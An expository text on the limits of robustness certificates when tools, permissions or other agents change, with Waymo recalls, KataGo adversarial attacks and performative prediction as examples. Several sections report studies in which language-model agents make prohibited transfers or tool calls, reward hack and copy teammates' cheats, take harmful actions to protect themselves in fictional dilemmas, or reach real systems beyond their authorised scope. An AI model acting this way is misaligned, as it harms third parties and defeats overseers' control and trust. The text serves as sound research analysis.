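According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), later work had not removed the trade-off, as no method yet improved robustness to invariance errors while preserving robustness to ordinary perturbations. One group had proposed a training objective to do this but did not report its effect on ordinary robustness.

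### Closed lanes, school buses and a hidden police officer

Many small changes in road traffic alter the right response. A freeway lane that was open yesterday may be closed tonight and look much the same apart from some signs and cones. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had repeated trouble with such closures in 2026.

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). By the end of June, Waymo had updated the software on all the affected cars.

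The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). California barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11. The state's motor vehicle department cited three cars that had entered an active closure on Route 101 and another that apparently tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

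The published explanations point to a capability failure. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes an official description of the autumn incidents as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, but the description does not explain why recognition failed. In May, some cars may have prioritised the wrong hazard, which is a mistake of judgement, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the cars were skilfully pursuing some other goal.

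The closures resemble the altered digits more than the cases of identical input, because cones and signs are visible. A distant row of cones may occupy few pixels in a camera image and still change what the car should do. A certificate that the car's action stays the same under any change to that many pixels would guarantee that the car drives on despite the cones. Waymo's measures in June included identifying planned construction zones better in advance, which supplies information that the cameras may not provide in time.

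School buses pose a similar problem because flashing lights and an extended stop arm change how a driver must respond to a familiar vehicle. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on before the lights were off or the arm was back in. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

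Another of the November recalls followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A picture from that moment could look just like one of an intersection with no officer. So, as with the stuck sensor in Cartpole, the current input alone does not determine the right response. A system that remembered the officer's last signal could still choose correctly.

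## New tools and permissions

An *affordance* is an action that a system's surroundings make available to it, such as calling a payment service. Developers change a system's affordances when they connect it to a new tool or expand what an existing tool is allowed to do. The parcel machine's third chute was a simple example of a new affordance that the existing proof did not cover. The same problem arises on a larger scale with language models that use tools, and researchers have studied it mostly by experiment.

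### Why the old proof does not cover a new action

Let A be the set of actions that exist when developers compute a certificate, and let f_a(x) be the score a policy gives to action a on input x. The policy takes the action with the highest score. An invariance certificate for action c at input x proves that

f_c(x′) > f_a(x′) for every other a in A and every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Once an action b is added, the policy will keep choosing c only if f_c(x′) > f_b(x′) as well, which the proof does not establish. Shrinking the radius does not help, because the inequality is unproven even at ε = 0, where the input has not changed. Two systems can have identical certificates even if one never chooses b and the other always does.

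The same gap appears in return certificates. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the old certificate guarantees an average of V, and adding b does not change how the system chooses among the old actions. If u is the probability that the system uses b at least once in an episode, then

new average return ≥ V − u

because the system behaves exactly as before until it first uses b. A system that uses b with probability 0.01 at each step will use it at least once in 100 steps with probability 0.63. A guaranteed average of 0.9 then falls to 0.27. The old certificate puts no limit on u, so on its own it guarantees nothing about the enlarged system. A robust Markov decision process does not fill the gap, since its set U describes what each old action might do and has no entry for b.

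Widening an agent's permissions can break the guarantee even when it adds no new actions. Suppose an agent can run commands on an isolated computer, and someone later connects that computer to the internet. The agent's list of actions is the same, but some of them now affect other people's machines. This violates the fourth condition for a bounded perturbation, that the world stays the same or changes only within a bound, whereas a new tool violates the first.

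### The objection that a tool is only text

A language model always outputs a string of text. A tool call is a string in an agreed format, which the surrounding software recognises and carries out. To add a tool, developers usually insert a description of it, perhaps 40 words long, into the prompt. On this view, the model has the same possible inputs and outputs as before, so the first condition holds, and the shift is an insertion with a definite edit distance.

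The objection is correct about the strings, but the other conditions still fail. If a user writes "Pay the March electricity bill," a model without a payment tool should explain that it cannot pay, but a model with one should check the bill and pay it. A certificate that the response stays the same under a 40-word insertion would guarantee that the model never uses its new tool. The consequences also change, because a payment call that would only be odd text without the tool moves money once software executes it.

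Some edits to tool descriptions can be described as bounded perturbations. If developers reword a description without changing what the tool does, the right response stays the same, so they could certify the model's choice over a stated set of rewordings. But a model can also gain internet access without any change to its prompt. The edit distance is then zero, and no measure of text can detect the shift.

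### The same requests with and without tools

A model that misuses a tool may have misunderstood the task, may never have been trained on such actions, or may be pursuing an unintended goal. The last two explanations can both be true, since a gap in training can leave a model with the wrong goal.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, as assistants at a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. Each model received the same prompts and rules in three conditions: without tools, with a transfer tool that let violations go through, and with one that blocked them. There were 50 prompts for each of five kinds of request, so the two models completed 1,500 runs across the three conditions.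 The table shows how often each model gave advice that broke the rules without tools, and how often it made or attempted a prohibited transfer with them.

| Request | Llama, text only | Llama, tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | none reported | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | none reported | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
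| Claims special authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The abstract reports that both models complied perfectly without tools, but only Llama did. For emergencies, Mistral broke the rules equally often with and without tools.

A model without tools cannot make a prohibited transfer, so one column measures bad advice and the other measures bad actions. Part of any rise between them, such as one from 0% to 85%, follows from that difference in definition. But Llama never gave prohibited advice in text and often broke the same rule when it could act, so its advice was a poor guide to its actions. The experiment covers one task in one simulated bank, with prompts designed to put the models under stress.

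Yu and colleagues also argue that blocking hides many attempts. For Llama's arithmetic requests, they report attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed ones in 41%. But they count violations as completed only in the condition where nothing is blocked, so blocking cannot explain the difference. The figures come from 100 runs, which is consistent with 50 in each tool condition. If the model broke the rule in 82% of runs in both conditions, dividing the completed violations by all 100 runs would give 41%.

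The results fit more than one explanation. Failures on the arithmetic requests could be due to incompetence. In one example, however, a model without tools correctly refused a $2,000 transfer because it was over the limit, but the same model made two $1,000 transfers when it had the tool. It evidently understood the limit, but it may have missed the rule against splitting transfers or given the user's request more weight than the rule. One example is not enough to tell which.

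### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Two larger studies used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models harmful requests with and without tools. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call when tools were available. The prompts in the tool condition also named the tools, and Gupta and colleagues caution that their design cannot separate the effect of having a tool from the effect of this wording.

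*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six commercial and open models from the start of 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Even when the prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, in 219 of about 4,500 runs they made a forbidden tool call and refused in the final reply. In some of these runs the model may have looked at the data first and then decided not to reveal it, which is less contradictory than refusing and acting at the same time. Either way, a certificate that the reply keeps the label "refuses" would have held in these runs without preventing the call.

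Much of the apparent safety in both studies came from models not using tools at all. With no special safety instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it made no calls at all in 74% of all its runs. In runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. In Gupta and colleagues' study, Command R, a small model, called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

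Gupta and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing in chat, which was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. In all five, weaker activity predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the activity to its chat level removed 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, but mostly because the models stopped calling tools. At least 80% of the calls they still made were unsafe. The learned refusal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts much more than which action it takes. One would expect this if training had taught the model when to decline and little about how to act safely.

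### Training for actions, and the effect of earlier tasks

An agent can have tools without using them unsafely. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies ordinary requests that become dangerous if an agent acts carelessly. In one, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a medicine but doesn't say what the new dose should be. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, guessed a dose and entered it in the record. After safety training on other tasks with tools, it asked the user for the dose.

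All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested did poorly before this extra training. One of the two evaluators gave them average safety scores between 1.2 and 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 3. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

Plaut trained four of these models for safety and then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

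Here S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help is the safety score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both is the safety score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. For example, scores of 2.5, 1.5 and 2.34 would give a persistence of 0.84. Persistence averaged 0.84 in the experiment, so 84% of the safety gain survived helpfulness training. This does not mean that the agents acted safely 84% of the time. When helpfulness training came first, almost none of the helpfulness gain survived later safety training.

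The result suggests that safety learned on tool tasks can last, at least in small models on one benchmark with one training method. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo it. The training and test tasks differed but came from the same collection, so the experiment does not test how safety carries over from chat to tools.

By Shah and colleagues' definition, the agent's carelessness was not a capability failure, because a short round of further training was enough to make it ask. Its earlier behaviour fits both a goal such as "complete the request as directly as possible" and a habit that nobody had trained away, and the experiment does not distinguish the two.

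An even smaller intervention changes behaviour considerably. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open models 400 harmful requests, either at the start of a session or after the agent had completed up to 20 ordinary tasks with the same tools. Every model was safer after the ordinary tasks, even though those tasks had no safety content.

| Model | Safe responses at the start | After 1 task | After 5 tasks | After 20 tasks |
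|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 39% | 55% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 46% | 53% | 62% |
| Qwen3 30B | 59% | 62% | 75% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83% | 88% | 90% | 92% |

The tools and the harmful requests were the same throughout, so having tools cannot alone explain how unsafe a model is. To find out which part of the history mattered, Sun and colleagues replaced the earlier requests, the agent's earlier responses, or both. Compared with a history of empty messages, adding only the requests raised safety by 17 percentage points on average, and adding only the responses raised it by 8. Sun and colleagues suggest that a series of ordinary tasks activates an "agent persona" that the system prompt alone does not.

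The models could evidently recognise many of these requests as harmful, so incompetence does not explain well the failures that disappeared. A stable wrong goal would not easily explain why reading an account balance or listing some files had such a large effect. Training that rarely included harmful requests at the start of a tool session would explain the pattern better, although Sun and colleagues did not examine how the models were trained. They recommend having an agent complete 5 to 10 ordinary tasks before users reach it, but two of the seven models still acted unsafely on more than a third of the harmful requests after 20 tasks.

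### Safety training that covers only conversation

The strongest evidence that safety training can work in conversation but fail when a model takes actions comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). In *reward hacking*, a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a model information about possible cheats and then trained it on programming tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to programming. Safety training with chat-style prompts then produced good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the model remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which it acts through tools.

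A guarantee about the chat prompts would have covered only the situations where the model behaved well. Of the cases in this section, this one looks most like a wrong goal, because the bad behaviour extended to unrelated tasks and persisted after training against it in other settings. But the reward had favoured cheating, as it does when models learn to seek a grader's approval, so goal misspecification played a part. The safety training also left a gap because it covered only chat.

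In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the link between cheating and wider misbehaviour with open models and tools. Models learned to cheat in most of their set-ups, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. When models learned about the cheats from documents before reinforcement learning, those that went on to cheat had average misalignment scores of 6% to 13%. Much of this came from one test, of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate was 65% in one run. In another set-up, the largest model became less misaligned. The study did not include a stage of chat-style safety training, so its results are not evidence for or against the contrast between chat and agentic tasks.

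Anthropic has since blamed a gap of this kind for failures in its own models. In tests with fictional workplace dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions to protect themselves or to reach an assigned goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training had generalised badly, or safety training had not covered these situations, so the models fell back on patterns from their pretraining text. The paper favours the third. Almost all the safety training at the time consisted of conversations without tool use. Misbehaviour also fell during reinforcement learning, but would be expected to rise under either of the first two explanations.

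One experiment added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety conversations. The tools were never useful for the task, yet the model improved slightly faster on the dilemma tests. Because the system prompts also changed, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the tools.

Other results from the same work suggest that the gap was not simply a lack of tool use. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of harmful actions across three dilemma tests after different kinds of additional training.

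| Additional training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas much like the tests, with good actions | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with good actions and reasons for them | about 3% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

The last set contained no tool use, and the user, not the model, had to decide what to do. It had 3 million tokens (fragments of words), compared with about 30 million in the others, and gave the best results on a broader set of alignment tests. The advice conversations are further from the tests than the near-copies are by any measure of text distance, yet they helped more. Distance between inputs is therefore a poor guide to which training will carry over to new tools or permissions. These are a developer's findings about its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues note that their tests cover a limited range of scenarios.

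### Four incidents on an open network

In a more serious case, the prompts did not reflect a change in permissions. In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each prompt described a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts and the models' commands would have been the same on a closed network, but with the connection open, the commands reached real systems.

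In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. It now considers that view too generous and identifies two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and they classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly classified only about 1% that way. The model could recognise the evidence, so simple incompetence does not explain its mistake.

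Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with changes. Hints that the network was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not significantly change what it did. Stating unambiguously that the target was on the public internet always stopped the original plan, although in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the assigned systems stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. So a longer history does not always make an agent safer. It did in Sun and colleagues' experiment, where the earlier tasks were harmless, but here the model was already pursuing a harmful plan.

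The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when replays included clues that nobody had authorised the attack. When an internal research model was given an explicit way to abandon the task without penalty, it did so in every replay that began at the point where its assigned target disappeared.

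Whether these incidents show a wrong goal depends on how one describes the goal. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. Each incident involved a single copy of a model, so cheating that spreads between agents did not contribute. But "complete the exercise" and "complete the exercise without harming outsiders" call for the same behaviour on a closed network, where there are no outsiders to harm. On an open network they can call for different behaviour, and the models often acted on the first. A gap in preparation also contributed, since Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope.

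Anthropic did not find a definitive root cause in training. In a simulated recreation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake. This was true of the recreation, so these rates may not carry over to real networks. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

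### A fixed list of permissions

A change in affordances can be bounded if developers list every permitted action in advance and software outside the model enforces the list. Let L be the list, including the permitted arguments of each call. The software compares each call that the model proposes with L, carries it out if it is there, and otherwise does nothing. Then

executed action ∈ L ∪ {do nothing}, for every input x

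This guarantee has no radius because it does not depend on how the model chooses, so it holds for misspelled requests, hostile ones and requests that nobody imagined. It does depend on the enforcement software working and on the list being complete, with no other route to the outside world. In the incidents, the restriction was written in the prompt, but the network did not enforce it.

An agent limited to individually safe calls can still combine them into a harmful sequence. Yu and colleagues' limit of $1,000 per transfer does not limit the total, since an agent can make many transfers. If the software also refuses any transfer that would take the day's total above $3,000, the bank can lose at most $3,000 a day through this tool, whatever the model does. Cartagena and Teixeira cite work in which individually harmless calls combined into harmful sequences in over 90% of attacks, and they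 acknowledge that checking each call separately would miss this.

A fixed list of tools also lets developers certify the model's choices when permissions change. If deployment can only switch ten listed tools on or off, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible menus of enabled tools, and developers can treat the menu as part of the input. For a request to translate a letter, the right response is the same under every menu. If the tools' effects also stay within stated limits, this shift meets all five conditions for a bounded perturbation. For a request to pay a bill, the right response depends on whether the payment tool is on, so developers must specify and check it separately for menus with and without that tool. With twenty tools there are over a million menus, and a tool not on the list needs a new proof.

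Cartagena and Teixeira tested enforcement in practice but gave no formal guarantee. Their software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the results of permitted ones. When the prompt contained no special safety instructions, the software reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although a change smaller than 10 to 13 points could have gone undetected. A permission list can therefore keep an agent's effects within known limits even when the agent's tendency to attempt forbidden actions has not measurably changed.

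## Other agents that respond

A permission list limits what a system can do, but not what the people and programs around it do. A delivery robot meets pedestrians, and a coding agent reads code written by other agents. After training, these others can change in two ways. They may simply be *different*, like a driver from abroad who would drive the same way whatever car was next to him. Or they may *adapt*, choosing their behaviour in light of what the system does. Developers can test a system alongside others that are merely different and expect a similar result next time, but a test with adaptive ones may be out of date as soon as they have studied the system.

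### Adaptation within a fixed set

A worst-case certificate covers every perturbation in its set, so it still holds when an opponent adapts its choice of perturbation within that set. Suppose a jammer can shift a robot's distance reading by up to 5 centimetres, and the robot has a certificate that it brakes at every such reading. The jammer can't stop the robot from braking, however long it studies the robot. Kumar, Levine and Feizi's policy smoothing extends this kind of guarantee to a whole episode, against an attacker who watches and reacts but can only change the observations within a fixed budget.

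Most other agents influence a system by acting on the world. If b_t is the other agent's action at step t, then

a_t = π(s_t), next state drawn from P(· | s_t, a_t, b_t)

The system observes the true state, so there is no perturbation δ_t. But the other agent's actions may lead to a real state unlike any in training. The observation then has no nearby training input to pair with, and the underlying state has changed too, so the shift can violate both the second and fourth conditions.

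The rules of a game can supply a different bound by limiting an opponent to legal moves. In noughts and crosses there are at most 9! = 362,880 orders in which to fill the board, so a computer can check them all and prove that a program never loses. This is a return certificate over a stated set of opponents' actions. In larger games the set is still well defined but too large to search, and it may be false that the program never loses.

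### A blocker that never stands up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, looked for opponents that could beat a trained agent only by moving their own bodies. In one simulated contest, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner had trained. The new blocker won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal one. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner moved poorly in response.

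Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this result. A limp blocker and one that moved at random were also unlike anything in the runner's training, and each won less than 1% of the time. In a penalty shoot-out, however, such opponents won 30% to 50% of episodes, so an opponent that is merely unfamiliar can sometimes do harm.

To find out how the trained blocker won, Gleave and colleagues hid its position from the runner by replacing the runner's readings of that position with constants. The table shows how often the blocker won.

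| Runner | Normal blocker | Adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Does not see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

The adversarial blocker therefore won by changing what the runner saw, with little physical interference. The runner that could not see the blocker was unaffected by readings of its position, which amounts to an invariance certificate of unlimited radius for those readings. This made the runner almost immune to the adversary but much worse against a normal blocker, whose position should affect where the runner goes. The digit classifiers that ignored meaningful changes had the same problem.

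Further training against the adversarial blocker protected the runner from that blocker. When the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new blocker that won, this time by physically obstructing the runner. Gleave and colleagues took this change of method as a sign that repeated rounds of training might protect against a range of opponents. Later work on the board game Go tested that idea.

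### KataGo and its repairs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The opponents could query KataGo's network during training and play, but they could affect the game only through legal moves. KataGo's strength depends on its number of *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, their best opponent won 97% of games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games.

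This opponent is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This looks like a capability failure, since KataGo badly misjudges one kind of position and nothing suggests it is pursuing a goal other than winning. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games.

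A return certificate against every legal opponent would rule out such losses, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many for the exhaustive check that works for noughts and crosses. Developers have therefore tried to train the weakness away. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences after the first repairs failed. The table compares how often three defended versions lost to the attack they were defended against and to a newly trained attack.

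| Defence | Losses to the old attack | Losses to a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against passing too early | 0 of 1,000 games | 96% at 4,096 visits |
| Ring positions added to training, network of May 2023 | 0 of 50 games at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | under 5% at 256 visits | 81% at 512 visits |

The rule against early passing was a defense against an earlier attack, in which the opponent tricked KataGo into ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. Researchers developed the ring attack in response to that rule. KataGo's developers then started a small share of its training games from ring positions, and kept adding examples as players and researchers found them. A network from May 2024, with more than twice as much of this training as the 2023 one, still lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits to another version of the ring attack. Tseng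 and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer to test whether the old design was to blame, but ring attacks beat the new network too.

The new attacks differ from the old ones mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People hardly notice the difference and find every version easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings in training, but not what they have in common. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be responsible, because a program that plays only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

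After the nine rounds, the defences had made the final network harder to beat at high visits than the undefended one. Raising its visits from 256 to 1,024 slightly more than quadrupled the computation needed to train a successful attacker. But requiring more computation from the attacker does not bound the defender's losses. These figures end with the network of May 2024, so they are not failure rates for the KataGo of 2025 or 2026.

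In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained adversarial teams that attacked successfully while observing only part of what the opposing team was doing. Retraining the victims against these attacks did not stop them, and further tuning the victims or switching among several policies reduced the attacks' success only moderately. Ma and colleagues recommend updating the deployed policies periodically and making them more diverse, which leaves attackers less time to study any one policy.

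### A partner that leads the wrong way

A partner can cause a failure without adapting. The agent that Shah and colleagues paired with a misleading partner came from the Cultural General Intelligence Team, whose paper *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes its training. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it must find by trial and error or by following an expert. With five spheres, a guess at the order is right one time in twelve, so following the expert works better than guessing. The expert disappears partway through, and the agent learns to remember the route.

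The first sphere always earns 1 point. After that, a correct next sphere earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 point, and going back into the last sphere earns nothing. Under these rules, ten visits behind an expert earn 10 points. Ten visits behind an *anti-expert*, which always goes to a wrong next sphere, earn 1 − 9 = −8. Shah and colleagues tested each pairing 100 times. Their page of *cultural transmission videos* summarises the results:

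| Partner in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Expert | scored about as well as the expert |
| Random mover | followed it and scored about as well as random movement |
| Anti-expert | followed it and scored far worse than a random policy |
| None | scored about the same as with the random mover |

The anti-expert differs from an expert, but it doesn't react to what the agent does. The agent sees it accurately, and the terrain and scoring rules are the same as in training. At the start, an anti-expert walking to its first sphere may look just like an expert, and following it brings no penalty. After the second sphere, the right response changes, and the agent has the information it needs to adjust because its past reward is one of its inputs. A certificate that the agent's action stays the same for every value of that input would guarantee that the agent ignores the penalty and keeps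 following.

Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as imitating the demonstration. In training, following the expert and scoring almost always went together, because an expert was always present early in each episode. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn to choose whom to follow. That could help with anti-experts, but a partner that adapts could gain the agent's trust by leading it correctly and then mislead it.

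### Coding agents that copy a cheat

Language-model agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when one of them cheats. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to treat test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway. In some conditions, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected.

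The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it played. Most used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows that model's cheating rate in several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
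| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Some agents cheated without an example to follow. In new teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when given that sentence.

The agents could have been honest by reporting a fault, and the same model usually behaved honestly when it worked alone, so incompetence doesn't explain the pattern. Vaid considers two explanations, that agents treat acceptance as permission and that the record shows them a method that works. Both probably contribute. The acceptance sentence led agents to cheat even when they could see no method, and many agents copied cheats that nobody had permitted. But agents could also learn from the sentence how to get their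 work accepted, so its effect doesn't show whether they believed cheating was allowed or tended to seek acceptance.

Models responded very differently to seeing an accepted cheat. With one in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

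Vaid tested how far cheating spreads in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task. In small teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

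Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but a cheat can also arise and spread without anyone planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents proving theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One agent found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick and wrote it into their own notes.

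A new entry in the shared record looks more like a bounded perturbation than most of the shifts in this section, because the tools are the same, the rule still forbids cheating, and the entry is an insertion of definite length. A certificate that an agent never cheats, whatever record it reads, would be useful, but it can't exist for most of the models Vaid tested, because they cheat after reading some records. A certificate limited to particular records would miss much of what agents write, because agents react to what they have read and, in Vaid's first experiment, every cheating agent wrote its own code.

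### A population whose reaction has a known limit

The best case for a bound on other agents' responses comes from statistics. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict. A traffic forecast, for example, sends drivers to other roads. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. The population has *sensitivity* s if, for any two models θ and θ′,

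W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ s |θ − θ′|

where W is the Wasserstein distance. A small change to the model can then cause only a small change in the data.

Suppose the developers keep retraining the model on the data that its latest version produced. This process converges to a single stable model if

s < m / b

Here m is the smallest curvature of the training loss in the parameters, and b bounds how fast the loss's slope changes as the data or parameters change. The proof analyzes one round of retraining from two different starting models.

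1. The two models produce data at most s |θ − θ′| apart.
2. That difference changes the average slope of the loss by at most b times as much.
3. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least m, the two retrained models are at most (sb/m) |θ − θ′| apart.

If sb/m is below 1, every round brings the models closer together, so the process settles at the same point from any start.

Suppose a clinic announces an expected wait of θ minutes. When it announces a long wait, some patients stay away and the actual wait gets shorter. If the loss for an actual wait z is ½(z − θ)², then m and b both equal 1, so the condition is s < 1. Each week the clinic announces the previous week's average wait. Suppose the average wait is 60 − 0.5θ in one town (s = 0.5) and 88 − 1.2θ in another (s = 1.2). In both towns, announcing 40 minutes would produce an average wait of 40 minutes.

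| Week | Announcement, s = 0.5 | Announcement, s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 35 | 28 |
| 3 | 42.5 | 54.4 |
| 4 | 38.8 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 40.6 | 60.7 |

In the first town the error halves every week. In the second it grows by a fifth, until the formula stops being realistic.

The first clinic also knows in advance how large each shift can be. If it changes its announcement by 4 minutes, the average wait changes by at most 2. The radius is therefore known before deployment, as required, but the right answer also changes, so an invariance certificate would still be the wrong guarantee. Other reactions leave the right answer unchanged, as when spammers reword messages that are still spam. If the developers know s for the rewording, they can use s |θ − θ′| as the radius in a Wasserstein certificate of the kind that Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues built.

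The clinic could estimate s by announcing slightly different times on randomly chosen days and measuring how the waits respond. This works when many people each react a little, their habits are steady, and the new model's announcements stay within the range tested. Sometimes a physical limit makes estimating s unnecessary. For example, if only a tenth of patients ever see the announcement, at most a tenth can react to it.

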